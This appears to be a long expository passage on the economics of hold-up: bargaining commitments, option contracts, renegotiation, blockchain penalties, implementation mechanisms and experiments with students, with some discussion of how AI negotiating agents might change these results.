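
Deals do fail in a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008 and restate in Ellingsen and Miettinen (2026), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*. Each side can attempt a commitment at a small cost, and the attempt holds with probability ρ. A party whose attempt fails is free to accept anything. In equilibrium both sides try to commit to taking everything. If only one commitment holds, that party gets the whole gain. If neither holds, a coin toss decides who makes a final offer. If both hold, which happens with probability ρ², there is no deal. The parties therefore agree with probability 1 − ρ², and each can expect a share of

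θ = (1 − ρ²)/2

Holding back would not help, because a party that did so would give up its chance of taking everything while still facing the other side's demand.

In the example with v = 20√i, commitments that hold half the time lower θ from 0.5 to 0.375, which reduces investment from 25 to about 14. A quarter of the deals also fail, so the joint surplus drops from 75 to about 42. The power to commit reduces the surplus by more than the equal split alone does, even though it favours neither side.

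Competition removes the problem in this model. If two suppliers can each do the work, neither attempts a commitment, because the buyer would turn to the other. But the buyer then takes the entire gain, so competition does little to help a supplier recover an investment.

People seem to avoid many of these collisions. In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, some pairs played a version where both sides could commit at once, and no commitment could fail or be withdrawn. Players in both roles again tended towards an equal split, and in later rounds almost none of the money was lost. Players of the ordinary ultimatum game, which has no commitments, were still making costly rejections. An equal split was an obvious point of agreement for these students, but AI agents with different ideas of a fair division may not have one.

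### What a small chance of obstinacy does

A bargainer can also gain from the possibility that it will never give in. In 2000 Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled bargaining between two parties, each with a small chance of being an obstinate type that names one price and never changes it. An ordinary party can imitate this type by repeating its own price. If the two prices conflict, both sides wait, and the longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be truly obstinate.

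A party that demands nearly everything weakens its own position, because the other gains little by conceding and so loses little by waiting. The greedy party's reputation for obstinacy then grows too slowly, and it usually has to give way at the start. When obstinate types are very rare and both sides know the seller's cost and the buyer's value, they settle almost immediately at Rubinstein's price, halfway between the two.

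Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, model an investment made before bargaining. A seller decides whether to adopt a technology that lowers its production cost. The buyer then offers a price, which the seller can accept or counter with a higher one. If the seller counters, each side waits for the other to concede. In an example that fits their formulas, the buyer values the product at $100. Production costs $70 with the old technology and $20 with the new one, so adoption costs $30 and saves $50 in production cost.

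If the buyer sees the decision, there is almost no delay, and the price is $85 with the old technology and $60 with the new one. Adoption raises the seller's margin from $15 to $40, a gain of $25, so the seller does not spend the $30. In general, the seller adopts only if the cost is at most half the benefit, as with θ = ½.

If the buyer cannot see whether the seller has adopted the new technology, it must choose between offering $85, which both kinds of seller accept, and offering $60, which only a seller with the new technology accepts. A seller with the old technology would lose $10 at that price, so it can credibly refuse and demand the full $100. The buyer concedes only after a delay long enough to use up half of the gain from trade. Without the delay, a seller that had adopted the new technology would also demand $100.

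In equilibrium, the seller adopts with a probability of about three eighths. If the probability were higher, the buyer would always offer $60, and the investment would not pay for itself. If it were lower, the buyer would always offer $85, and the seller would then always adopt.

| | Chance of adoption | Delay | Joint gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 100% | None | $50 |
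| Buyer sees the decision | 0% | Almost none | $30 |
| Buyer cannot see it | About 37.5% | Often | About $30 |

Hiding the decision leads to some investment, but with these figures the delay cancels the whole benefit, so the parties end up no better off than if the technology had never been invented. Pei and Vairo show that for other figures the parties can end up worse off.

Whether a seller adopts when its decision is hidden depends on the size of the benefit. If the new technology lowered the cost only from $70 to $60, and adopting it cost $6, a seller whose decision was visible would still refuse, since it would gain only $5. Gul's result suggests that a seller whose decision was hidden would almost certainly adopt, because the buyer would have too little to gain from a low offer that only some sellers accept. Improving the technology can therefore make adoption less likely, because it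 gives the buyer a reason to try that offer.

Pei and Vairo suggest that this may help explain why some farmers in Pakistan have been slow to adopt a pest-resistant cotton that buyers cannot easily tell from ordinary cotton. In one sample from Punjab, only 62 per cent of households with large landholdings grew it. Pei and Vairo acknowledge that poor access to credit is another explanation, and the adoption rate alone is not enough to separate the two.

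These results hold even as the chance of meeting an obstinate type shrinks towards zero, but only if the possible types include sellers who hold out for the buyer's entire value. In Jack Fanning's 2023 model, which excludes such sellers, the parties agree without delay. Excluding them may be harder with AI agents, because a firm can instruct an agent to repeat any price, including one that leaves the buyer nothing.

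## Long-term contracts, option contracts and renegotiation

An investor loses by bargaining after it has spent its money, so the obvious remedy is to agree on the price first. A contract signed before the investment can fix anything a court can check later, such as the price, the quantity, the delivery date and the payment due if one side backs out. It cannot make the price depend on the investment if only the two parties can see what the investor did. A buyer who uses a machine every day may know that the supplier skimped on fitting it but be unable to prove it in court. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

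### One game under four contracts

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* uses a game in which a seller can adapt a unit to one buyer's needs at a cost of $8,000. The unit is worth $10,000 to the buyer unadapted and $22,000 adapted, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it therefore adds $12,000 of value, for a net gain of $4,000. Both parties first decide whether to take part, and both get nothing if either declines. The seller then decides whether to adapt the unit. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted it, but a court cannot verify this.

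With no contract, the buyer names a price after seeing the unit. The seller has no other customer and will accept any positive price, so the buyer offers 0, or 1 if the seller would turn down 0. Adapting would cost the seller 8 and bring in nothing extra, so it doesn't adapt.

A fixed price of 15 guarantees the seller's revenue whether or not it adapts, so the seller has no reason to adapt. It would keep 15 by doing nothing and only 7 by adapting. The buyer foresees this and refuses to sign a contract to pay 15 for a unit worth 10. The buyer would sign at a price of 9, but the seller would still save 8 by not adapting.

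An option contract lets the buyer decide, after seeing the unit, whether to buy it at 15. If the buyer declines, there is no sale at all. The buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10, so the seller has to adapt to make the sale. Adapting costs the seller 8, which leaves it 7 of the 15 it receives.

Now suppose the buyer can let the option lapse and then make its own offer. If the seller has adapted, the buyer gains 7 by using the option but 22 by letting it lapse and offering 0. The seller foresees this and does not adapt. Human pairs have often invested under such an option anyway, but the language-model agents in that study never did.

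| Contract | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 | No adaptation; seller 0, buyer 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | 7 | 15 | Buyer refuses to sign; both 0 |
| Option at 15 | 7 | 0 | Adaptation; seller 7, buyer 7 |
| Option at 15 that the buyer can replace with its own offer | −8 | 0 | No adaptation; seller 0, buyer 10 |

The option without renegotiation works only within a range of prices. If c is the cost of adapting, L the value of the unadapted unit, H the value of the adapted one and K the option price, the condition is

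max(c, L) < K < H

The seller would lose money on the sale if the price K were below c. If K were below L, the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, so the seller would not pay to adapt it. The buyer would never buy if K were above H. With the numbers here, K must lie between 10 and 22.

The price within that range determines who gets the gain. At 15, the buyer ends up with 7, which is less than the 10 it would get by trading without a contract. A buyer with that alternative would insist on a price below 12 or, at a price of 15, an upfront payment of more than 3 from the seller. Both sides can still gain, because the option raises their joint profit from 10 to 14.

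A buyer that can let the option lapse will use it only when bargaining would cost more, so the option caps the price but sets no floor. This can discourage investment. Suppose the seller bargains well enough to keep 80 per cent of the unit's value. Without a contract, adapting the unit raises the seller's revenue from 8 to 17.6, a gain of 9.6, which justifies the cost of 8. With a renegotiable option at 15, the buyer would use the option on an adapted unit and bargain over an unadapted one. Adapting would then raise the seller's revenue from 8 to 15, a gain of only 7, so the seller would not adapt.

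### Whose payoff the investment raises

Renegotiation does much less damage when an investment benefits the investor directly, for example by lowering a seller's own costs. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that simple option contracts lead to efficient investment and trade in this case. The seller holds the option to deliver, and the payment depends on whether the seller does so, so the courts must be able to verify delivery.

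Ordinary contracts can achieve something similar through the usual remedies for breach. Under specific performance, a court orders a party to do what it promised. Under expectation damages, a party may break the contract if it pays the other side's lost profit. Edlin and Reichelstein's *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (1996) showed that with either remedy, a contract for a well-chosen quantity at a fixed price can induce one party to invest efficiently, even though both sides expect to renegotiate.

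For example, suppose a seller can invest to lower its cost by $1 a unit. The contract is for 100 units, but the buyer will need either 50 or 150, with equal probability. Once they know which, the parties renegotiate to the right quantity and split the gain equally.

If the buyer needs only 50, the seller can still insist on delivering 100, and the investment makes that right worth $100 more. Cutting the order to 50 gives up $50 of the cost savings, and the seller bears half of that loss in the new deal. The investment therefore brings the seller $75, although it saves only $50 in production. Edlin and Reichelstein call the extra $25 a breach subsidy. If the buyer needs 150, the seller keeps the full $100 saved on the contracted units but only half of the $50 saved on the rest. The seller therefore gets $125 of the $150 saved, and Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing $25 a holdup tax.

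The seller's average return is $100, which is also the average saving. With no contract, it would have kept only half of that. In general, if Q is the contracted quantity, q the quantity needed and θ the seller's share of what they bargain over, the seller's return on each dollar of unit savings is

Q + θ(q − Q)

If Q equals the average quantity needed, this averages out to the full saving for any θ, so the seller doesn't have to be a good bargainer.

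Edlin and Reichelstein point out that the contract has no effect on the negotiations if neither party would sue to enforce it. They suggest setting the price high enough that the seller would want to enforce the contract, with an upfront payment to share the gains. When both sides invest, expectation damages generally fail because the party that breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy, but specific performance can protect both investors under certain conditions.

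Now change one detail of the example, so that the seller's investment makes each unit worth $1 more to the buyer instead of $1 cheaper to produce. The right to deliver 100 units at the agreed price is then worth no more to the seller than before. The seller gains only from its share of the renegotiation, and its return is

θ(q − Q)

With an equal split, this is −$25 if the buyer needs 50 units and $25 if it needs 150, so the investment returns nothing on average. Without a contract, Q would be zero and the average return would be $50. The contract is worse than none because it entitles the buyer to 100 improved units without paying for the improvement.

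Hausch and Che's *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999) calls an investment cooperative if it benefits the other party and selfish if it benefits the investor. If an investment is cooperative enough and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, they may do no better with a contract than without one. Adapting the unit is a cooperative investment, which is why the renegotiable option did not help the seller. The timing of renegotiation also matters. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites a 2007 result by Joel Watson that contracts can achieve the most when renegotiation is impossible and the least when it happens after the parties have completed the contract's own procedure. In the adaptation game, the buyer makes its new offer after the option has lapsed.

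Later work has qualified this pessimism. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* finds that contracts are generally valuable under looser assumptions about what the parties know. Evans's *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (2005) challenges the assumption that renegotiation has only one possible outcome. In one version of Evans's contract, the buyer sets the terms after the investment, and the seller has a permanent right to trade on those terms. The seller can trade at once or hold out for a new contract, and either course can be an equilibrium. If both parties expect the seller to hold out whenever the buyer's terms are too harsh, the buyer has a reason to offer good terms. Some cases also require one party to deposit money as a guarantee.

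This solution depends on expectations that the written contract alone does not create. It also assumes that holding out can change the buyer's mind. A buyer that has irrevocably committed to a price would not change it, and the seller would again do best to accept.

### Evidence from coal

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested whether firms use long contracts for protection by studying 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. A power station built at the mouth of a mine depends heavily on that mine, while a station with good transport links can buy from several. The data strongly supported the prediction that parties sign longer contracts when relationship-specific investments matter more.

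Coal contracts were long by the standards of most trade. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, they lasted about 14 years on average in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s, and the spot market accounted for only about 15 per cent of sales.

The correlation does not prove that specific investments cause long contracts, because a utility chooses both together. A utility with a long contract may feel safe enough to build next to the mine. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, therefore used an outside change, the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, and compared how coal purchasing changed among utilities that the law affected differently. The results supported the predicted link between specific investment and the form of the contract. Neither study measures how much hold-up the contracts prevented.

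### How far a contract can stretch

Benjamin Klein, who co-wrote the printing-press article, offered an explanation in 1996 for why hold-up happens even when firms foresee it and write contracts to prevent it. Most agreements rely on both written terms and each side's fear of losing future business. These hold the deal in place as long as neither side could gain more by breaking it than it would lose. Klein called the conditions under which this is true the self-enforcing range.

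Some added figures for the printing press example illustrate the idea. Suppose 200 days remain on the contract. The publisher could extract up to $2,000 a day from the owner, or $400,000 in all, by breaking its word, but other press owners would hear about it and charge the publisher $500,000 more in future. The publisher therefore keeps its word. Then the second publisher, the owner's only alternative customer on the site, goes out of business. The first publisher can now extract almost $3,000 a day, or almost $600,000 in all, so breaking its word becomes profitable. If the owner could also expect to win $150,000 in court, breaking its word would cost the publisher $650,000, and it would still honor the deal.

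Stricter written terms do not always make a deal safer, because one side can use them to hold up the other if circumstances change. In 1967 the aluminium producer Alcoa agreed to smelt metal for the manufacturer Essex at a price tied partly to a general index of industrial prices. After 1973 Alcoa's electricity costs rose much faster than the index. Essex insisted on the contract price and resold some of the metal at a large profit, until a federal court revised the price in 1980. Essex could take advantage of Alcoa just by enforcing the contract. Klein argued that, for this reason, firms may deliberately leave terms vague and rely more on reputation.

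### Can software rule out renegotiation?

The adaptation game requires an option that the buyer cannot replace with its own offer. Two parties can write such an option into a contract, but once the seller has adapted and the option has lapsed, both would rather make a new deal than leave a unit worth 22 unsold. They could agree in advance on a large penalty for renegotiating, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual loss, and the parties can agree to drop a penalty that one would owe the other.

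Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, propose a penalty that nobody can waive. The parties would write it into a smart contract, a program that makes payments automatically on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single participant can alter). If the program detected a forbidden deal, it would send the offender's money to randomly generated accounts and publish their keys, so that anyone could take it. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet, but under this scheme there is no third party to pay.

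Holden and Malani argue that a court could not undo the transfer without controlling most of the network's computing power or currency. If the court instead ordered the other party to compensate whoever paid the penalty, the program could raise the penalty by the same amount.

In the adaptation game, the program would penalise the buyer for getting the unit at any price below 15. If the buyer let the option lapse and got the unit for nothing, it would have 22 minus the penalty, compared with 7 from using the option. The penalty must therefore exceed 15, the full price of the unit, and the program must be able to collect it. Holden and Malani accept that parties with too few assets would have to settle for smaller penalties and more risk of hold-up.

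The buyer might still get around the program with a side deal. It could offer to use the option at 15 only if the seller also bought something worthless from it for 14. The seller has already adapted, so it would rather keep 1 than nothing. Holden and Malani suggest extending the penalty to other deals between the two parties, though this would also block legitimate trade. To detect such deals, the program would need access to the parties' messages and bank accounts, and it could still miss a conversation in person.

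Another objection is that such a program cannot distinguish hold-up from an honest adjustment, such as a higher price for a supplier whose costs have risen. Courts struggle with this distinction too. In the Alaska salmon case, the trial court sided with the fishermen and the appeal court with the company. Later research found that the fishermen may reasonably have thought their nets inadequate, but also that they had met others earning twice as much. Holden and Malani advise barring all changes only when the expected cost of hold-up exceeds the cost of inflexibility.

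Mistakes would also be costly, because the program would hold a company to a draft it accidentally sent as its final offer. Governments might also ban such penalties, although Holden and Malani think a ban would be hard to enforce because both parties want the penalty when they sign. Holden and Malani disclosed that they had both consulted for a blockchain-application startup and that Malani advised another company using the technology.

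AI agents might make some of this easier, because if an agent negotiates only through recorded messages, a program can check everything it agrees to. That is rarely possible with human staff. But the company behind the agent could still make a side deal through an employee or another agent. Reputation may offer less help. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out that parties to smart contracts can use pseudonyms that are hard to trace, so a party that behaves badly may not suffer for it later. An agent dealing with an unknown account would have to rely almost entirely on the code.

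Software that can bind a buyer to a fair contract can also bind it to an unfair demand, so the outcome depends on which commitment comes first. Under a renegotiable option, a buyer could wait until the seller had adapted and then activate a program that makes it forfeit 30 if it ever pays more than 1, and the seller would have to accept 1. But if the buyer already faced a penalty of more than 15 for buying below the option price, this tactic would leave it with less than the 7 it gets by using the option, so it would have no reason to try.

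A buyer could also commit before any contract exists, for example to refusing any option priced above 10.5. The seller would then make only 2.5 by adapting, instead of 7. Because the seller has not yet spent anything and can reject any contract that doesn't cover its cost, the demand can take most of its profit but can't make it lose money on the investment.

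## Whether a designed mechanism can remove hold-up

The buyer and the seller both know whether the seller has adapted the unit. A court cannot tell, but it can read whatever they put in writing. Economists have therefore looked for contracts that give the parties a reason to report the truth, so that the price can depend on the report.

Moore and Repullo point out in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) that if both parties are asked for the facts and punished when they disagree, every matching pair of reports is an equilibrium, including the false ones. But they showed that if the parties value something like money, a game played in stages can link the facts to almost any outcome the parties want, and three stages are enough. The method is called subgame-perfect implementation, after the kind of equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out when the time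 came.

### Three stages and a fine

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues consider a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both parties can see the good's value and want to trade at half of it. Their contract has three steps.

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". If the seller accepts the report, the buyer pays 35 for a high report or 10 for a low one.
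2. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party and receives a new offer. The price is now 75 after a high report and 25 after a low one.
3. If the buyer takes the new offer, the seller receives the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25 to the third party, who destroys the good.

The new offer tests whether the buyer reported truthfully. Only a buyer who values the good at 70 would want it at 25, so a buyer who accepts that price after reporting "low" has lied.

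| True value | Report | What follows | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | High | No challenge | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | Low | No challenge | 60 | 10 |
| 70 | Low | Challenge, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| 70 | Low | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| 20 | Low | No challenge | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | Low | Challenge, buyer accepts | −30 | 50 |
| 20 | Low | Challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
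| 20 | High | No challenge | −15 | 35 |

Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer reports "low". If challenged, the buyer gets 20 by accepting and −25 by refusing, so the buyer accepts. The seller expects this and challenges, because doing so brings 50 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with 20 instead of the 35 that a truthful report would have brought. If the good is worth 20, a challenged buyer refuses, which costs the seller 25, so the seller does not challenge an honest low report. The seller never challenges a high report, because no buyer would pay 75. If both parties know the value and each is sure that the other will reason this way, the only equilibrium is a truthful report with no challenge and no fine.

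These prices give the seller only 25 of the 50 that an investment would add by raising the value from 20 to 70. A larger fine would allow a steeper price schedule. The buyer tells the truth as long as

new offer after a low report + fine > price after a high report

With a fine of 60, the parties could set the prices at 70 and 20, since 25 + 60 is more than 70. The seller would then keep the whole return on an investment that benefits only the buyer, and could pay the buyer something upfront for agreeing. A simple option contract can also protect a single investor if nobody can renegotiate it, but the staged game can handle cases where the price must depend on more facts.

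### The challenge to incomplete contracts

Oliver Hart and others had based a theory of why firms own assets on the gap between what the parties can see and what a court can verify. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that the gap need not matter. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates their argument with a coal mine whose manager reports the cost of supplying a power station. Suppose the cost is 30 and the manager reports 40. The station challenges the report and says the cost is 30. The manager pays a fine and must then choose whether to supply at 35. Supplying at that price earns 5 if the cost is 30 and loses 5 if it is 40, so the manager's choice shows which figure is true.

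Maskin and Tirole extended the argument to events that the parties cannot describe in advance. If the parties can foresee how much the possible outcomes might be worth to them, they can agree now on how payments will depend on those values. They can describe the goods later, once they know what the goods are, and use a game of this kind to induce honest descriptions.

A contract might assign bargaining power without any fines. Hart describes an arrangement in which both sides may send signed price offers, and coal delivered without a signed offer counts as a gift. The power station offers slightly more than the mine's cost, and the mine asks for far more. The mine delivers anyway, because it can show a court the station's offer and collect that price. The station never shows the court the mine's offer, since it would rather claim that the coal was a gift. The station therefore gets nearly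 all the gain and can safely build next to the mine, but the mine's manager has no reason to cut costs.

Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanism, Hart knew of no real contract that used one like it. He doubted that this was because judges might refuse to enforce it, since capable judges would eventually have understood something so useful. He concluded that the parties are not fully rational, and turned to a theory in which a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to.

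### Renegotiation and slight doubt

The fines have to go to a third party, who might secretly agree to give one side its money back. Hart answers that such an agreement would be hard to enforce if the contract had declared it illicit. Maskin and Tirole also showed that a suitable lottery can replace the third party if at least one side is risk-averse.

Renegotiation is harder to deal with. In the example, the third party destroys the good if the buyer refuses the new offer, although both parties would rather save it and trade. Suppose they can save it, and the buyer can bargain the price down to almost nothing. A buyer who has lied about a good worth 70 would then refuse the new offer and end up with 45 after the fine, instead of the 20 it would get by accepting. The seller would lose 25 by challenging, so it accepts the low report and the price of 10. A larger fine would not help, because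 the buyer has already paid it by the time it decides whether to refuse.

In 1999 Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and John Moore, used renegotiation to defend the theory of incomplete contracts. In Segal's model the parties might trade any of a large number of goods, and only later learn which one is worth trading. As the number of goods grows, even the best contract becomes hardly better than none. Hart says these results require that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use a third party, and can always renegotiate after the contract's procedure has ended. He calls these strong assumptions and says he is not comfortable with them.

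Another objection is that the parties may be slightly uncertain about the good's value. Suppose each gets a separate signal of the value that is usually right, and both report and challenge honestly. A buyer with a low signal reports "low", and the seller unexpectedly challenges. The seller must have seen a high signal, so one of the two signals is wrong, and the buyer cannot tell which. The buyer now expects the good to be worth 45 on average, and so accepts the offer at 25. But if challenged buyers accept, a seller with a low signal should also challenge, and collect 50 instead of 10. Honest play therefore cannot be an equilibrium, even if the signals are wrong only one time in a thousand.

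In *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Holdup Problem*, Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden show that mechanisms of this type may fail to produce even approximately truthful reports as the doubt shrinks towards zero. They argue that this weakness extends to a wide class of games played in stages. A 2012 version has two more authors, Kunimoto and Tercieux.

The harm from this doubt depends on which equilibrium the players reach. In one that Aghion and colleagues calculate, where signals are wrong 5 per cent of the time, buyers who care only about money still report honestly. Sellers with a low signal challenge 28.5 per cent of honest low reports, and buyers refuse slightly more than half of the resulting offers. By the same formulas, an error rate of 1 per cent would reduce these false challenges to about 5 per cent. In another equilibrium, buyers lie and sellers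 do not challenge them, because sellers expect buyers to refuse every new offer.

### What people did with the fines

Aghion and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play the game with values of 70 and 20. Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten in which the signals were wrong either 5 or 10 per cent of the time, changing partners every round.

With perfect information, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93 per cent of lies and fewer than 5 per cent of honest reports, and buyers caught lying accepted the new offer more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 reported "low" in 31 per cent of cases, and still did so in about a quarter of cases during the last four rounds.

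Many of the buyers were afraid that the seller would challenge an honest report. Such a challenge would cost the buyer at least 25, while a liar could be sure of 20. In further sessions with perfect information, involving 90 students, buyers also estimated how likely sellers were to challenge honest and false reports, and had a financial reason to answer truthfully. On average, they put the chance of a challenge at 30 per cent after an honest high report and 59 per cent after a lie. The true rates were 9 and 85 per cent. Under the buyers' average beliefs, telling the truth would be worth about 17 and lying about 36. Under the true rates, telling the truth was worth about 30 and lying about 26. Buyers who always lied never found out that sellers rarely challenged honest reports.

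In 73 per cent of the cases in which a buyer told the truth, the buyer's stated beliefs implied that lying would have earned them more. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty rather than from the fines.

Small errors in the signals made matters worse. Buyers lied in 46 per cent of cases when signals were wrong 5 per cent of the time, and in 52 per cent when the error rate was 10 per cent. In extra sessions with an error rate of 1 per cent, buyers lied about as often as they did at 5 per cent.

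When Aghion and colleagues removed the seller's power to challenge a high report, lies fell to 7 per cent among students who had perfect information in the second half of their session. This supports the explanation that buyers lied out of fear. Lies were still at 27 per cent among those with a 10 per cent error rate in the second half. The simpler game also fails when both parties have to report.

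*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) tested a mechanism in a full hold-up game. A seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. The buyer then reported a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and the price rose with the report. A challenge to the report brought a fine of 250 and a new offer at 5 more than the reported value. In theory, the seller makes the more valuable good, the buyer reports its true value, and each earns 70, compared with 50 for the buyer and 40 for the seller without the mechanism.

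Student buyers exploited a weakness in the mechanism by telling small lies. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report that sellers chose the costly investment 57 per cent of the time, and that buyers then understated the value slightly in 54 per cent of cases. When buyers reported 240 for a good worth 260, sellers challenged only 18 per cent of the reports. Sellers had good reason to hesitate, because buyers refused about 80 per cent of the new offers they received after lying, and after a refusal both sides paid 250.

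Refusing was a cheap way to take revenge. A buyer who had reported 240 could gain 15 by buying the good at 245. Refusing gave up that 15 and left the seller 745 worse off, so each unit of harm cost the buyer about 0.02. In the experiment with values of 70 and 20, a liar had to give up 45 to make the seller 75 worse off, or 0.60 per unit of harm, and few did. Revenge is cheaper when buyers can report more finely spaced values, because the new offer has to lie between the reported value and the next possible one, so a buyer caught in a small lie gains less by accepting it.

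When Fehr and colleagues let students drop the mechanism before a round began, most pairs did. Two redesigns did little better. Lower prices made truthful reports more attractive to buyers, and the rate of small lies after the costly investment fell to 16 per cent, but buyers still refused 80 per cent of justified challenges and only 35 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism. With a smaller fine, some buyers reported the lowest possible value and paid the fine, and 36 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism.

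In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), the same three economists report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with a redesigned mechanism that accounts for the urge to retaliate. It makes the seller feel wronged exactly when the seller should challenge. So the earlier failures count against particular designs, and a designer who knows how the players are likely to behave may be able to avoid them.

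### What changes when the players are AI agents

These experiments used students, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference. Better calculation alone might not help much, because most of the students in the first experiment handled the last two stages correctly. Their mistake was to misjudge the other side. A buyer who is sure that the seller will challenge a lie should tell the truth unless the chance that the seller will challenge an honest high report exceeds 25 per cent. An AI seller could reassure the buyer by letting it test the seller's software, if the buyer could also check that the same software would play the game.

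An agent that cares only about profit would accept the good at 245 and not spend 15 on revenge. But it would lack the preference for honesty that seems to have kept many students truthful. The fines would be unnecessary if an agent reliably told the truth and the other side could be sure of its honesty.

Binding commitments could do more damage to the mechanism than spite. Moore and Repullo's design removes a false equilibrium because that equilibrium rests on a threat the liar would not carry out. Suppose the buyer's agent binds itself to refuse every new offer and proves this to the seller before reporting. It then reports "low" for a good worth 70. A seller that weighs only the consequences of its own choice accepts 10, because a challenge would cost it 25. The seller would have received the same 10 without investing, so the hold-up problem returns in full.

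The seller can use the same tactic. If its agent first binds itself to challenge every low report, the buyer of a good worth only 20 loses 25 by telling the truth and 15 by reporting "high". The buyer therefore reports "high" and pays 35, so the fine intended to protect the seller's investment makes the buyer overpay. The seller now receives 35 whether it invests or not.

A seller committed to challenging only false reports would be safe, provided the buyer learned of this commitment before making its own. The buyer would lose 25 by lying and refusing, and would earn 35 by telling the truth. But a program written into the contract could not enforce this policy, because it cannot distinguish false reports from true ones. The commitment would have to be part of the seller's own agent, in a form the buyer could inspect.

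If both agents work from the same tamper-proof log of what the seller did, they may come close to the shared certainty about the facts that the theory requires. But a court could probably read that log too, and then an ordinary contract could tie the price to it. The mechanism is needed for facts that leave no such record, such as how useful a piece of software is to the buyer's business. Two agents with different data are likely to disagree slightly about those facts.

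Software might also collect the fines. A program like the one Holden and Malani propose could hold deposits from both sides and destroy the money when the rules require it, so the parties would not have to trust a third party. But the program would not stop the companies behind the agents from agreeing privately to save the good and trade after a refusal. Hart doubted that anyone could enforce a secret agreement with the collector of the fines, but software that collects a fine could also enforce a promise to refund it.

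## Fairness and investment in laboratory experiments with people

People often invest without a contract or mechanism to protect them. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, tested a simple version of the hold-up problem with business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor, about $8 at the time, to create 100 kronor of value. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and the seller could accept the proposal or reject it, which left both with nothing. Each pair played once, anonymously.

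If the buyer and seller cared only about money, the buyer would offer 1 krona and no seller would invest, but 14 of the 40 sellers did. Buyers offered them 49 kronor on average, and the most common offer was 80, which gave each side a profit of 20. Investors lost an average of 13 kronor, far less than the predicted 59.

A buyer might offer more than 1 because it cares about the seller's payoff, fears a refusal, feels bound by a promise, or thinks a contract entitles the seller to a certain price. These motives can be hard to tell apart from a single offer, but they protect an investor to different degrees.

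### Buyers who share

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal results. A person's utility is

own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

When a buyer who is ahead gives the seller one krona, the gap between them shrinks by two, so giving is worthwhile for the buyer whenever β exceeds one half. Such a buyer keeps giving until both have gained equally, which means offering 80. A buyer with a lower β offers only the minimum the seller will accept. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that 40 per cent of people have a β above one half and 30 per cent have a β of zero.

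These estimates fit the Stockholm offers fairly well, since almost 30 per cent of buyers offered 80, but they fit the investments less well. Ellingsen and Johannesson calculate that in this model no seller should invest if more than a quarter of buyers are entirely selfish. They suspect that some students invested by mistake or because they enjoyed playing.

Buyers may also reward a seller for investing, whatever the final division. In an experiment by Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), average investment exceeded the theoretical prediction. Partners treated a higher investment as fair behaviour that deserved a reward, and investors anticipated this.

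Sharing can also weaken remedies that work in theory. Suppose an investment raises the joint value from 100 to 150, and the partner could earn 80 elsewhere. Under the outside-option principle, the partner gets 80 either way and the investor keeps the extra 50, so the investor should invest efficiently. Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) tested this in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* and found less investment than was efficient. When the outside option was too low to matter, hold-up was milder than predicted. A preference for equal division could explain both results, since partners with a good alternative would still expect part of the extra 50, while those without one would take less than they could.

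In Sloof (2008), *Price-setting power vs. private information*, private information also had no effect on how much the 160 participants invested, contrary to theory. Either the buyer or the seller could spend I² to raise a good's value to the buyer to 4,000 + 100I, and the efficient investment was I = 50. The seller could sell elsewhere for either 0 or 4,000, with equal probability. If the buyer sets the price and knows this alternative, the buyer pays no more than the alternative, so the seller should invest nothing. If only the seller knows it, an investment of I = 40 should make the good valuable enough for the buyer to pay 4,000 rather than risk losing it. Participants did invest more when the investor had the power to set the price.

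Sloof also describes an earlier experiment in which hiding the investment from the buyer encouraged people to invest, but only when investing was expensive and fairness gave them little reason to do so. Hiding an investment also prevents the buyer from rewarding it.

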